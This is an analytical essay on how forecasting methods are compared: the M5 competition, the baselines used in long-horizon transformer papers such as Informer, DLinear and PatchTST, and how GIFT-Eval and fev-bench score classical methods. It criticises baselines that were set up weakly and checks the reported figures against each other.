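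M5, held in 2020, used daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin. Teams forecast 28 days of sales for each of the 30,490 combinations of product and store (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). The organisers summed these forecasts by product, department, category, store and state. This gave 42,840 series at twelve levels, the highest being total sales across all ten stores.

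Teams received more than five years of sales data and three kinds of covariates: weekly prices, special events such as the Super Bowl, and the days when each state allowed shoppers to use SNAP food benefits. The organisers treated SNAP days as a form of promotion.

They scored each series by the root mean squared scaled error,

$$\mathrm{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{Q}}, \qquad \text{where } Q = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} |y_{i+1} - y_i|^2 .$$

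The M5 error measure, RMSSE, is a squared-error version of MASE with the plain naive rule in the denominator. The organizers chose squared errors because many products sell nothing on most days, so a method could get a low absolute error by always forecasting zero. Within each level, series with higher revenue counted for more. All twelve levels had equal weight, so the top nine made up three quarters of the score even though they contained only 154 series.

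The most accurate of the 24 benchmarks was ES_bu (bottom-up exponential smoothing). It automatically selects an exponential smoothing model for each product in each store and adds up the forecasts to get the totals. To forecast a product, it uses no covariates or data from other products.

Of the 5,507 teams, 415 (7.5%) beat ES_bu, and only 35.8% beat the seasonal naive rule. The winner, an undergraduate, had an average error 22.4% lower than ES_bu's. The winning method used LightGBM, which builds a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Each forecast was the average of six models, out of 220 trained on different groups of products.

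Most of the leading M5 entries relied on LightGBM, a decision-tree method. The best entirely neural entry used 43 LSTM-based networks and came third, with an error 20.2% lower than ES_bu's. The runner-up used N-BEATS to forecast the larger totals and adjusted its LightGBM forecasts to match them.

Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, suggests provocatively reading the 7.5% as a new method's rough chance of beating bottom-up exponential smoothing (ES_bu), but concedes that many teams may have lost interest. Most submitted only once, and 12.2% made at least one submission that beat ES_bu, though some of them selected a different one for the final scoring. A company that assigned staff to the problem for months would probably have better odds.

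The winner's margin should also be discounted somewhat, because it compares the best of thousands of entries with a benchmark that nobody was competing to improve, over a single four-week test period. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the margin, since 42 teams beat ES_bu by more than 15% and similar tree-based methods had won earlier retail contests.

M5 also shows why it helps to let experts tune their own methods. The organisers ran four machine-learning benchmarks, two of them trained across all products. All four had a higher average error than the seasonal naive rule, and the exponential smoothing benchmark ES_bu had an error 30% lower than the best of them. With only the organisers' own runs, exponential smoothing would have appeared far better than machine learning, but the leading teams won clearly with machine learning on the same data.

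### Single products and totals

The winner's lead was large for total sales and small for single products. The table shows revenue-weighted average RMSSE for selected aggregation levels. ESX is an exponential smoothing benchmark with some covariates.

| Level | Series | ES_bu | ESX | Winner | Winner's lead over ES_bu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 0.426 | 0.350 | 0.199 | 53% |
| Store | 10 | 0.580 | 0.627 | 0.400 | 31% |
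| Department within a store | 70 | 0.728 | 0.779 | 0.573 | 21% |
| Product, all stores | 3,049 | 1.012 | 1.026 | 0.966 | 5% |
| Product within a store | 30,490 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.884 | 3% |
| Average of all 12 levels | 42,840 | 0.671 | 0.679 | 0.520 | 22% |

About 94% of the winner's overall lead comes from the 154 series in the top nine levels. Kolassa found that the winner had a lower squared error than ES_bu on only 58.5% of all series, and that ES_bu beat all five prize-winning teams on 19.3%.

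A small improvement on single products can be valuable because random errors partly cancel when forecasts are added up, while shared errors accumulate. Suppose a method forecasts 10,000 products. Each forecast has an independent random error of about 2 units and is also 0.1 units too low because the method leaves out a holiday effect. Correcting for the holiday reduces the typical error on a single product by about 0.1%. In the total, the random errors add up to about 200 units and the shared error to 1,000, so the same correction reduces the total error by about 80%.

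The level that matters depends on the decision. A store manager who restocks shelves needs forecasts for single products, and ES_bu was nearly as accurate as the winner at that level. Kolassa adds that many stores can order only in packs, often of twelve, so a slightly better forecast frequently leads to the same order. Someone planning a whole store's staff or deliveries would gain much more from the winning method.

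Summing forecasts can also make a comparison unfair. Nixtla's *Amazon's AutoML vs open source statistical methods* compares automatic ETS with Amazon Forecast, a commercial service that chooses among neural and statistical models. On M5's overall score, ETS without covariates had an error of 0.672, while Amazon Forecast with covariates had 1.618. But for single products within a store, both scored 0.914. Nixtla used Amazon's median forecasts, whereas M5's score rewards forecasts of the mean. If a product sells one unit on 40% of days and none on the others, its median is zero. A thousand such products sell about 400 units a day, but their medians add up to zero. This mismatch probably explains much of Amazon's poor result, so the test is weak evidence for ETS. Nixtla also has a commercial interest in the result, as in its Prophet comparison.

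### Prices and promotions for one side only

ES_bu used only past sales, while its rivals could also use prices, events and SNAP days. More than nine in ten teams did worse than ES_bu despite having access to this extra information. The winner's lead over ES_bu is harder to interpret than these losses, because it could come from the covariates, from learning across products, or from the ability of decision trees to represent non-linear effects.

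Two benchmarks, ESX and ARIMAX, help isolate the effect of the covariates. They are exponential smoothing and ARIMA models with two added variables, the number of states with a SNAP day and an indicator for special events. Both forecast only total sales and divided the result among products according to recent shares. ESX's average error was 6% lower than that of the same method without covariates, and ARIMAX's was 13% lower than plain ARIMA's. For total sales, the two variables reduced the smoothing method's error from 0.470 to 0.350, closing 44% of the gap to the winner's 0.199.

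Much of the winner's advantage in forecasting total sales may thus have come from using calendar data. The same covariates made almost no difference for single products, but this is weak evidence about their value, because ESX applied one overall calendar effect to every product, even though SNAP benefits can buy only food. Neither benchmark received prices, which several leading teams found important, and neither combined covariates with separate models for each product. M5 therefore shows that the leading systems were better than what many retailers use, but not how well a classical model with full calendar and price data would have done.

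According to Kolassa, however, Walmart's steadily low prices and few promotions make its sales unusually easy to forecast with exponential smoothing. Most retailers promote products often and in varied ways. At those retailers, a method without promotion data would miss many of the largest sales peaks, so its defeat would be even weaker evidence about the quality of its equations.

### Ensembles and newer retail data

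Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, compares ten global models on retail data. One is a linear regression, which helps separate the benefit of the input information from that of the model. Using past sales, calendar variables and events, the regression had an average error of 0.760 on M5's product-store series, tested over a full year. That was within 3% of the best single model, XGBoost, another tree-based program, which had 0.739. The four neural networks with M5 results all did worse than the regression, with errors between 0.799 and 0.847. These scores use different weights and scaling from the contest's own.

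The ranking was very different on VN1, a 2024 competition dataset with weekly sales of 15,053 products from 46 retailers. There, a basic neural network was the best single model, with an error of 1.554, compared with 1.898 for XGBoost and 6.535 for the linear regression. Zanotti took settings from leading contest entries where possible, and notes that many well-tested settings were available for M5 but not for VN1. The success of tree-based methods on M5 may therefore be partly due to years of tuning on that dataset.

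Zanotti reports in the abstract that ensembles consistently improve accuracy, but the point forecasts support this only on VN1. The best ensemble there combined two networks and had an error 5% lower than the best single model's, but took about twice the computing time. On M5, the best ensemble scored 0.741, slightly worse than XGBoost alone, and took almost four times as long. Zanotti also chose the ensembles' members by their accuracy in the test itself, which makes the ensembles look better than they should. Retraining the models less often saved money and reduced accuracy only slightly. Even with no retraining for a year, the ensembles' point errors rose by less than 3%.

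The study includes no exponential smoothing or ARIMA model, so it cannot show whether any of these systems beats a classical method on VN1. The computation required is a poor reason to leave out classical models. Nixtla fitted automatic ETS and Theta models to all 30,490 M5 series in about 14 minutes, and *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) found that retailers can reduce computation further and still get good accuracy by considering fewer smoothing and ARIMA models.

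### Statistical or machine learning

M4's organisers sorted the entries into statistical methods, machine learning, combinations and hybrids. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) argues that the division between statistics and machine learning does not rest on fundamental differences between the methods and is probably "tribal". It favours more specific criteria, such as whether a model is local or global.

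The leading entries do not divide neatly into classical and deep models. Smyl's method combines Holt-Winters-style equations for each series with a neural network shared between series. FFORMA uses machine learning to average mostly statistical forecasts. The M5 winner used neither a classical forecasting model nor a neural network. Statistical models can also learn across series, as a linear regression trained on thousands of products does. Combining different types of model continues to work well. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* combined statistical, neural, tree-based and pre-trained models. Learning a linear weighting of their forecasts reduced the average quantile error by about 5% compared with taking the median, and took only about ten seconds more.

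In their M5 paper, Makridakis and colleagues also distinguish between structured and unstructured methods, citing Barker's 2020 commentary on M4. They describe the M5 entries as "unstructured", meaning that teams tried many models and inputs and kept what worked in validation tests. A structured method such as ETS starts from an assumed form. This distinction helps explain why M4 and M5 favoured different methods. Assumptions are useful when a series is short and comes without dates or covariates, as in M4, and less necessary when thousands of related series share the same calendar, as in M5.

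The old labels still indicate roughly what software, skills and computing a company will need, but they are much less useful for explaining accuracy. All of M5's top 50 methods used machine learning, but essentially all also trained across many products, and the five prize-winning entries all used covariates. ES_bu did none of the three, so its defeat cannot show which difference mattered most.

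## Long-horizon transformer papers and the baselines they used

Since late 2020, many machine-learning papers have proposed transformers for forecasting hundreds of steps ahead. Unlike in the M competitions, where rival teams submit forecasts, the researchers who propose a network set up every baseline themselves or copy its scores from an earlier paper.

### Nine datasets and one test procedure

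Most of these papers use some or all of the same nine datasets. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes them as follows.

| Dataset | Contents | Series | Time step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Oil temperature and load of electrical transformers in China | 7 each | 1 hour | 17,420 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same measurements, taken more often | 7 each | 15 minutes | 69,680 |
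| Electricity | Consumption of 321 clients | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 |
| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco freeways | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 |
| Weather | Temperature, humidity and other readings from Germany | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 |
| Exchange-Rate | Currencies of eight countries | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 |
| Illness | Flu-like illness in the United States | 7 | 1 week | 966 |

The usual horizons are 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, or 24 to 60 weeks for Illness. For each forecast, the model receives a fixed number of recent values, called the look-back window. *xPatch* (2024) gives the common length as 96 steps, or 36 for Illness. After each forecast, the window moves forward, usually by one step, and the model forecasts again.

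Researchers standardise each series by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation, then average the squared errors over all windows, steps and series, and often over the four horizons. A score of 0.16 corresponds to a typical error of 0.4 standard deviations. Always forecasting the training mean would score about 1 if the test period resembled the training period. Standardising stops series with large values from dominating the average. However, unlike MASE and OWA, which give at least a rough indication, the score does not show whether a model beats a seasonal naive forecast.

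The look-back window matters a great deal because 96 steps can be shorter than a seasonal cycle. On hourly data, 96 steps cover four days, so the input excludes the same hour of the same weekday last week. A Holt-Winters model with a weekly period would carry that information in its seasonal terms. On the Weather dataset, 96 steps cover only 16 hours, less than one daily cycle.

*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) argues that small improvements in these averages risk becoming the goal of the research. A single average also doesn't show whether a model improved tomorrow's forecast or next month's, which would matter to anyone using the model.

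### ARIMA and Prophet in the Informer paper

Long-horizon transformer papers largely follow *Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). Informer reduces computation by calculating attention in full for only the most informative positions, and it forecasts the whole horizon in one pass. Its tests predate the standard procedure and use five datasets, with horizons of up to 960 steps. Its Weather data came from the United States and are different from the later dataset of the same name.

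ARIMA and Prophet appear only in the tests on single series. The table shows mean squared errors for oil temperature in ETTh1.

| Horizon (hours) | Informer | ARIMA | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.115 |
| 48 | 0.158 | 0.175 | 0.168 |
| 168 | 0.183 | 0.396 | 1.224 |
| 336 | 0.222 | 0.468 | 1.549 |
| 720 | 0.269 | 0.659 | 2.735 |

The three methods are close for the first two days, and then the classical ones fall far behind. Zhou and colleagues write that they set the comparison methods "as recommended" and list the settings they searched for several neural networks, but not for ARIMA or Prophet. They do not state whether ARIMA had a daily cycle, how much history either method received, or whether they refitted the models during the test. Their reference for ARIMA is a study of stock prices, which have no comparable daily cycle, and this weakly suggests that the ARIMA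 model was non-seasonal.

Some of the Prophet results cannot be right, because the mean absolute error can never exceed the square root of the mean squared error. For ETTh1 at 720 hours, that root is 1.65, but the paper reports a mean absolute error of 3.253. Seven of Prophet's 25 pairs of scores break this rule, so at least one number in each is wrong. ARIMA's scores on ETTh2 are possible but odd. At 24 hours, its mean absolute error is 0.445 and its mean squared error is 3.554, which would require a few very large errors among mostly small ones.

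### One fit or a fresh window

A trained network keeps its weights during the test but receives new observations before every forecast. A classical model fitted once and extrapolated across the whole test period receives no new observations, so it may be forecasting months ahead while the network forecasts one day ahead.

Suppose 98% of a series' deviation from its usual pattern carries over from one hour to the next. The best forecast $h$ hours ahead then has a squared error, as a share of the deviations' variance, of

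$$1 - 0.98^{2h}.$$

This averages 37% over the next 24 hours and 97% over the next 720. A curve fitted weeks earlier doesn't reflect the current deviation, so its error is 100% at either horizon. Its squared error is 2.7 times as large as necessary in the one-day test but only 3% too large in the 30-day test. But if the level of the series drifts permanently, the old curve is at a disadvantage at long horizons too.

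Refitting at every window would solve the problem, but it takes a lot of computation. Four months of hourly test data contain 2,161 windows of 720 hours, so Prophet would need 2,161 fits for one series. Traffic, with 862 series, would need about 2.4 million. ARIMA and exponential smoothing can instead keep their parameters and update only the level, seasonal terms or recent errors with each new observation, which takes less computation and is the closest equivalent to what the network does. Prophet has nothing comparable to update, so a fair test would refit it at intervals, such as once a day, or test every method at fewer forecast origins.

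Judging by Informer's results on ETTh1, Zhou and colleagues probably did not fit ARIMA and Prophet once and extrapolate those fits across all the test windows. If they had, each hour would have had the same forecast in every window that contained it. Longer windows would only have given more weight to the middle of the test period, so the error at 720 hours could have been at most about a third higher than at 24 hours. The reported error is 24 times as high for Prophet and six times as high for ARIMA. They may have refitted or updated the models. Alternatively, they may have scored them only on the first stretch after the training data, in which case each classical score would come from a single window while the network's came from thousands.

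In *Do We Really Need Deep Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2021), Elsayed, Thyssens and colleagues fitted some of their baselines only once. They compared deep models published between 2016 and 2020 with gradient-boosted trees, the type of method that won M5. They gave the trees a window of recent values and trained a separate model for each future step. They also ran a "naive" version of the trees that predicted each value only from covariates at the same moment. They fitted this version and ARIMA to the training data and evaluated both on the test data without refitting.

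On 70 electricity series, windowing the inputs cut the trees' root mean squared error from 524 for the naive version to 126. The best competing method, a form of matrix factorisation, had an error of 136. Elsayed and colleagues report that the windowed trees were strongly competitive on all the single-variable datasets except traffic.

ARIMA scored 181, much worse than the windowed trees but better than two neural networks, which scored 404 and 1,095. If ARIMA forecast the whole test week at once, it was forecasting up to 168 hours ahead, while the trees forecast at most 24. The study corrected this kind of disadvantage for the trees but not for ARIMA, so it is only weak evidence that trees beat ARIMA, though it is good evidence that inputs matter.

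### How the classical columns disappeared

Zeng and colleagues compared five transformers with simple linear models in 2022, but included neither ARIMA nor Prophet. They noted that earlier transformer papers had used only baselines that forecast one step at a time and feed each forecast back in, so errors accumulate. This is true of ARIMA, but they wrongly counted Prophet among these methods, when it calculates its curve directly for any future date.

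Copying scores from earlier papers made it easy to leave classical methods out. Zeng and colleagues took most of their transformer results from the 2022 paper on the transformer FEDformer. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), which introduced the transformer PatchTST, took its single-series baselines from Zeng and colleagues. *TimeMachine* (2024) took its baselines from the paper on another transformer. Copying saves computation and prevents authors from quietly weakening a rival model, but it also repeats the earlier papers' choices, including their omission of classical methods.

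*Time-LLM* (2023), which adapts a language model to forecasting, leaves classical methods out of its full long-horizon table but compares its model with automatic ARIMA, ETS and Theta in a separate appendix table. In that table, it reports a mean squared error over 22% lower than the second-best method's. This margin is uncertain because, as Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues note in *Seeking SOTA* (2026), several later studies got results for Time-LLM that differed from the published ones.

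Where automatic ARIMA did appear, it could be badly restricted. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) examined a 2022 comparison in which it had done poorly on these datasets, and found that the search had allowed a look-back of at most five values. On hourly data, five values cover only five hours, so the model cannot reach back to the same hour on the previous day unless it also has seasonal terms.

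*PatchDecomp* (2026) also omits classical baselines. It compares its network with nine others on seven of the datasets, and the simplest is a linear model from Zeng and colleagues. ETSformer, which appears in *xPatch*, is a transformer rather than an exponential smoothing method.

### DLinear and its relatives

The best-known of these linear models is DLinear. It processes a look-back window $x$ of $L$ values in three steps. It first smooths the window with a 25-step moving average to get a trend, and subtracts the trend from the window to get a remainder. It then multiplies each part by its own table of weights, with one row for each future step. Finally, it adds the two results. If $A$ stands for the moving average, the forecast is

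$$\hat y = W_1 A x + W_2 (x - A x) = \big[W_1 A + W_2 (I - A)\big]\,x .$$

The expression in square brackets is a single weight matrix, so apart from constants, DLinear can only produce forecasts that a plain linear model could also produce. The split only changes how training finds the weights.

DLinear is a linear autoregression that forecasts all the steps directly. It uses the same weights for every series in a dataset, so it is a global model. Like any linear model with a long enough window, it can reproduce the seasonal naive forecast. The weights it learned on Traffic are similar to that forecast's, with the largest ones linking values whole days and especially whole weeks apart.

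NLinear, a second version, subtracts the window's last value from every value in it, applies one table of weights and adds the last value back. If the whole window shifts up by 10, so does the forecast. If all the weights are zero, NLinear gives the naive forecast.

DLinear avoids the leakage that Hewamalage and colleagues warn about, which occurs when a series is smoothed before it is split into training and test data. A centred 25-step average uses the 12 values after each point, so smoothing the whole series would leak the start of the test period into the training data. DLinear smooths only the values inside the look-back window.

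The table shows the mean squared errors that Zeng and colleagues reported for DLinear, FEDformer and Repeat, their name for the plain naive rule.

| Dataset | DLinear, 96 steps | FEDformer, 96 steps | Repeat, 96 steps | DLinear, 720 steps | FEDformer, 720 steps | Repeat, 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 | 0.203 | 0.246 | 1.647 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 | 0.466 | 0.626 | 2.811 |
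| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 | 0.323 | 0.403 | 0.465 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 | 0.643 | 1.195 | 0.823 |
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.376 | 1.295 | 0.472 | 0.506 | 1.339 |
| ETTh2 | 0.289 | 0.346 | 0.432 | 0.605 | 0.463 | 0.588 |

DLinear usually wins, often by 20% or more. Its worst result is on ETTh2 at 720 steps, where it loses to both FEDformer and Repeat. NLinear scores 0.394 there and beats FEDformer in all 36 combinations of dataset and horizon, so the success of the linear models does not depend on picking the best version for each dataset after seeing the results.

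The linear models' advantage over the transformers depends partly on the look-back window, which was 336 steps for the linear models and 96 for the transformers. Zeng and colleagues defend this choice by showing that with longer windows, the transformers' errors stayed flat or grew, while the linear models' errors fell. Giving each method the window that suits it is reasonable, but it changes what the comparison measures. With 96 steps, the plain linear model's error on ETTh1 was 0.400 at the shortest horizon and 0.515 at the longest, and FEDformer beat it at all four horizons by 2% to 6%. On Exchange-Rate, the linear model still won easily with the shorter window.

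Two further experiments make it doubtful that these transformers used the order of the data well. When the researchers randomly shuffled the values in each ETTh1 window, the linear model's error rose by 81% and FEDformer's by 73%, but Informer's rose by only 2%. They also simplified Informer in stages. Its error at 96 steps on ETTh1 fell from 0.865 to 0.613 when they replaced attention with linear layers, and to 0.400 when only a linear layer remained.

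These results discredit the now-outdated transformers of 2019 to 2022 on these datasets, but they are weaker evidence about classical baselines in general. The linear models show how well a long autoregression on a single series can forecast, which casts doubt on Informer's ARIMA results. In the tests on oil temperature alone, NLinear had an error of 0.081 on ETTh1 at 336 hours and 0.080 at 720 hours. The Informer paper reported 0.468 and 0.659 for ARIMA on the same variable. Informer's error at 336 hours was similar in both papers, at 0.222 and 0.202, so a difference in scaling is unlikely to explain the gap.

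### Repeating the last exchange rate

Zeng and colleagues found that a naive forecast, which repeats the last value, beat every transformer they tested on Exchange-Rate. Its squared error was 45% lower than FEDformer's at 96 days and 31% lower at 720. Informer's error at 96 days was about ten times that of the naive forecast. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the transformers had learned sudden, random movements in the training data and extrapolated false trends from them.

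The result is unsurprising because exchange rates are close to a random walk. But papers had reported progress on this dataset by comparing deep networks only with each other. Saqur and colleagues cite this as a standard example of a missing baseline. Hewamalage and colleagues say such mistakes happen because evaluation practice is less established in forecasting than in fields such as classification, so newcomers are unaware of the problems.

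DLinear barely passes this test either. It ties with the naive rule at 96 and 336 days and does better at 192 and 720. Measured by absolute error, the naive rule is slightly better at every horizon except 720 days.

Repeat is a much poorer baseline on Electricity and Traffic. It uses the value from a single hour as the forecast for every hour of the day and night, and its error is well above the roughly 1 expected from always forecasting the mean. A seasonal naive rule with a weekly cycle would have been the right minimum, but Zeng and colleagues did not include one. The large margins over Repeat on these datasets therefore show little more than that the data have a cycle.

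### PatchTST and the effect of tuning

PatchTST, from late 2022, was the main defense of transformers. It cuts each series into short segments, called patches, and applies attention to the patches instead of single time steps. It could also use a look-back window of 336 steps, so the earlier trouble with long windows came from particular transformer designs.

*Learning to Embed Time Series Patches Independently* (2023) lists PatchTST and DLinear side by side. On ETTh1, PatchTST's squared errors at the four horizons are 0.375, 0.414, 0.431 and 0.449, an average of 0.417. DLinear's average is about 1% higher, at 0.423, but NLinear's average in Zeng and colleagues' results is lower than both, at 0.413. On ETTh2 at 96 steps, PatchTST's error (0.274) is 5% lower than DLinear's (0.289) but only 1% lower than NLinear's (0.277). The claim that newer transformers beat the linear models thus depends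 partly on which linear model a paper includes. But the ETT sets have only seven series each, and a transformer might gain more on larger collections such as Traffic.

*CombinationTS* (2026) tested the contribution of attention by tuning PatchTST and a version called PatchLinear, which replaces the transformer with an identity step that leaves its input unchanged. On ETTh1, the lowest error with the transformer was 0.379 at 96 steps and 0.450 at 720. With the identity step, it was 0.364 and 0.437, about 3% to 4% lower. On ETTm1, the best settings for PatchTST changed considerably from one horizon to the next, while PatchLinear's stayed stable. A transformer therefore needs more tuning to reach its best accuracy, and a paper that runs it with one fixed setting may underrate it, although tuning did not put it ahead on ETTh1.

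Equal tuning has to include the look-back window. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (2025) searched over window lengths along with the other settings. On one dataset, DLinear did best with 512 or 720 steps at every horizon, while TimeMixer, a more complex network, sometimes did best with 96 or 192. Giving both models the same 96-step window would have favoured TimeMixer over DLinear.

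Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* that new models keep beating previous ones in their own papers, but that inconsistent testing and reporting make these wins unreliable. In the first version, from 2025, they urged researchers to put less effort into more complex models and more into rigorous, standardised evaluation. The published version recommends reproducible settings and statistical tests. Such tests would help in judging margins like PatchTST's 1%, which could easily come from the random starting weights.

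### A long autoregression against recent networks

Saqur and colleagues argue that most of the nine datasets have strong cycles that continue from the training period into the test period, so simple models can forecast them well. They bring a classical method back into the comparison with Auto-AR, a linear autoregression that Xu and colleagues developed by simplifying automatic ARIMA. The paper's main results table includes Auto-AR but covers only the four ETT sets.

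Auto-AR uses a statistical test to decide whether to difference the data, then uses an information criterion to choose how many past values to include. It fits the weights to all the series in the dataset together. It leaves out ARIMA's past-error terms, which makes fitting fast enough to consider windows of up to about 512 steps. Xu and colleagues found these long windows critical to its accuracy.

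The table below shows the squared errors in *Seeking SOTA*, averaged over the four horizons. TimeMixer++ is a 2025 network trained on each dataset. LLM4TS adapts a pre-trained language model.

| Model | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-AR | 0.395 | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.255 |
| DLinear, original scores | 0.423 | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.267 |
| PatchTST, later run | 0.507 | 0.391 | 0.402 | 0.290 |
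| TimeMixer++ | 0.419 | 0.339 | 0.369 | 0.269 |
| LLM4TS | 0.404 | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.251 |

Auto-AR is more accurate than PatchTST on all four datasets and at least as accurate as TimeMixer++. LLM4TS beats Auto-AR on three of the four, but by no more than about 4%. Auto-AR's results are impressive for a method whose basic form is about a century old, and a paper that omits it as a baseline could easily present a small gain over other networks as progress.

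The comparison with PatchTST is unfair, however. Saqur and colleagues copied the results for most of the specialist networks from the TimeMixer++ paper, which reports an error of 0.460 for PatchTST on ETTh1 at 96 steps. The 2023 comparison with DLinear reported 0.375. A shorter look-back window probably explains the higher error, because the TimeMixer++ paper also reports 0.397 for DLinear, very close to the 0.400 that Zeng and colleagues found for a linear model with only 96 steps of input. Auto-AR could use about five times as many. Against PatchTST's better average of 0.417, Auto-AR's lead on ETTh1 shrinks from 22% to 5%.

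Published scores also vary between runs of the same model. On ETTh2 at 720 steps, DLinear has an error of 0.605 in the original paper, 0.839 in the TimeMixer++ rerun and 0.743 in Saqur and colleagues' rerun. These differences are larger than most of the improvements that new papers report. A table that merges results from several papers is enough to place Auto-AR among the leading models, but not to rank them.

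The argument about cycles is convincing for Traffic and Electricity, where people's routines repeat daily and weekly. It is less clear for some of the other datasets. In the ETTh1 training data, the automatic labels in the paper's charts show a main cycle of 24 hours for only three of the seven variables. In the Weather data, temperature has a strong daily cycle but wind and rain do not, and Exchange-Rate has no strong cycle.

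The first version of *Seeking SOTA*, from March 2026, is also unfinished in places. In one sentence, Saqur and colleagues postpone discussing counterarguments until they have replaced "placeholder citations" with real sources. The appendix describes the Weather data as hourly readings from nearly 1,600 American locations. That is the dataset in the Informer paper, but the statistics elsewhere in *Seeking SOTA* match the German Weather dataset. These mistakes do not affect the ETT scores. More seriously, Saqur and colleagues call for seasonal naive, ETS and ARIMA baselines but report results for none of them. They also give no autoregression scores for Traffic or Electricity, where, by their argument, simple methods should do best.

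## Leaderboards for time-series foundation models

On a leaderboard, developers test their models on the same datasets, and the same code scores the results. The organisers usually run the classical baselines themselves, so every later submission appears beside the same baseline scores. This stops developers from picking a weak ARIMA model to make their own look better. But if the organisers set up ARIMA badly, the mistake affects every comparison with it.

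GIFT-Eval and fev-bench are two of the main public leaderboards for foundation models. Salesforce researchers created GIFT-Eval, and a mostly Amazon team created fev-bench. Both companies also compete on the leaderboards with their own models, Salesforce's Moirai and Amazon's Chronos.

### Classical baselines in GIFT-Eval

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) contains 23 datasets with about 144,000 series, recorded at intervals from ten seconds to a year. Varying the time step and forecast horizon gives 97 test configurations. The medium and long horizons are 10 and 15 times as long as the short one, up to 900 steps.

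The five classical baselines are the naive and seasonal naive rules, AutoARIMA, AutoETS and AutoTheta, all from Nixtla's software. Each method uses at most 1,000 observations per series and has one day to finish a dataset on a 96-core server. If it runs out of time, it receives the seasonal naive rule's score. Aksu and colleagues gave the deep networks more attention, trying 15 combinations of settings for each network in each configuration. They also chose Moirai's look-back window from four lengths between 1,000 and 8,000 steps.

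The 1,000-step cap on history was not unusually low in 2024, when Google's foundation model TimesFM used only 512 steps. But it is low for the tests with the longest forecasts. On hourly data, a method must forecast the next 30 days from six weeks of history.

GIFT-Eval's main score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in practice averages the pinball loss over several quantiles, such as 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Aksu and colleagues divide each method's CRPS by that of the seasonal naive rule, so a method that scores below 1 is better than the rule. In 2024, the largest Moirai model averaged 0.593, and PatchTST, which they trained on each dataset, averaged 0.563. AutoARIMA averaged 0.811 and AutoTheta 1.41. The main tables leave out AutoETS to save space.

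AutoTheta's poor score is partly due to how the results were averaged. Its average rank over the 97 configurations was 15.2, better than the seasonal naive rule's 16.6, even though its average CRPS was 41% worse. The published averages are consistent with an arithmetic mean of each method's CRPS divided by the seasonal naive rule's, which gives a lot of weight to a few very bad results. A method that halves the error on one dataset and doubles it on another scores 1.25, whereas a geometric mean would give 1. AutoTheta's ratio was 0.96 at short horizons but 2.06 at long ones.

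### Classical baselines in fev-bench

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compares models on 100 tasks, 46 of which have covariates. Its baselines include the same automatic methods and a statistical ensemble that takes the median of four methods' forecasts and came sixth in M4.

The classical models again use at most 1,000 observations. If a model takes more than six hours on a task, it gets the seasonal naive rule's score for that task. The seasonal cycle is limited to 200 steps. A day has 288 steps in five-minute data and 1,440 in one-minute data, so the automatic methods could not model a daily cycle on the 13 tasks with such data. The organisers derive the seasonal period from the time step, so an hourly series gets one cycle even if it has both a daily and a weekly pattern. Shchur and colleagues warn that a change in a common data-handling package can alter the inferred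 period, and with it the MASE.

Foundation models can use much more history than the classical methods. Chronos-2, for example, accepts 8,192 steps, or about eleven months of hourly data. Having less history probably makes the classical methods somewhat less accurate, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. TiRex, from the company NXAI, uses at most 2,048 steps and is still far ahead of them.

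fev-bench summarises accuracy in a skill score. For each task $r$, it divides the model's error $E_r$ by the seasonal naive rule's error $B_r$, then takes the geometric mean over all $R$ tasks:

$$S = 1 - \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R} \frac{E_r}{B_r}\right)^{1/R}.$$

A skill of 20% means an average error 20% below the seasonal naive rule's. Halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out in this average. The organisers limit the ratio of the model's error to the naive rule's on each task to between 0.01 and 100, so one extreme ratio cannot decide the result. They also report a win rate, the chance that a model has a lower error than another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task.

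The table shows results for selected models. Point skill uses MASE, and quantile skill uses the pinball loss at nine quantile levels, scaled the same way as MASE.

| Model | Quantile skill (%) | Quantile win rate (%) | Point skill (%) | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3 | 91.4 | 35.5 | 0.8 |
| TiRex | 42.6 | 83.3 | 30.0 | 0.2 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 38.9 | 67.0 | 26.5 | 0.3 |
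| AutoARIMA | 21.3 | 41.4 | 11.6 | 20.1 |
| Statistical ensemble | 20.7 | 45.5 | 16.4 | 146.9 |
| AutoTheta | 5.5 | 27.9 | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.0 | 19.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| AutoETS | −26.8 | 33.0 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

AutoETS has a higher win rate than the seasonal naive rule but a much lower quantile skill, which suggests a few extremely bad results. Five tasks at the maximum ratio of 100 would produce a skill of −26%, even if AutoETS tied with the rule on the other 95. Its point forecasts are slightly better than the rule's, so the problem is mostly in its prediction intervals. Using this AutoETS score as the classical baseline would greatly exaggerate a paper's improvement.

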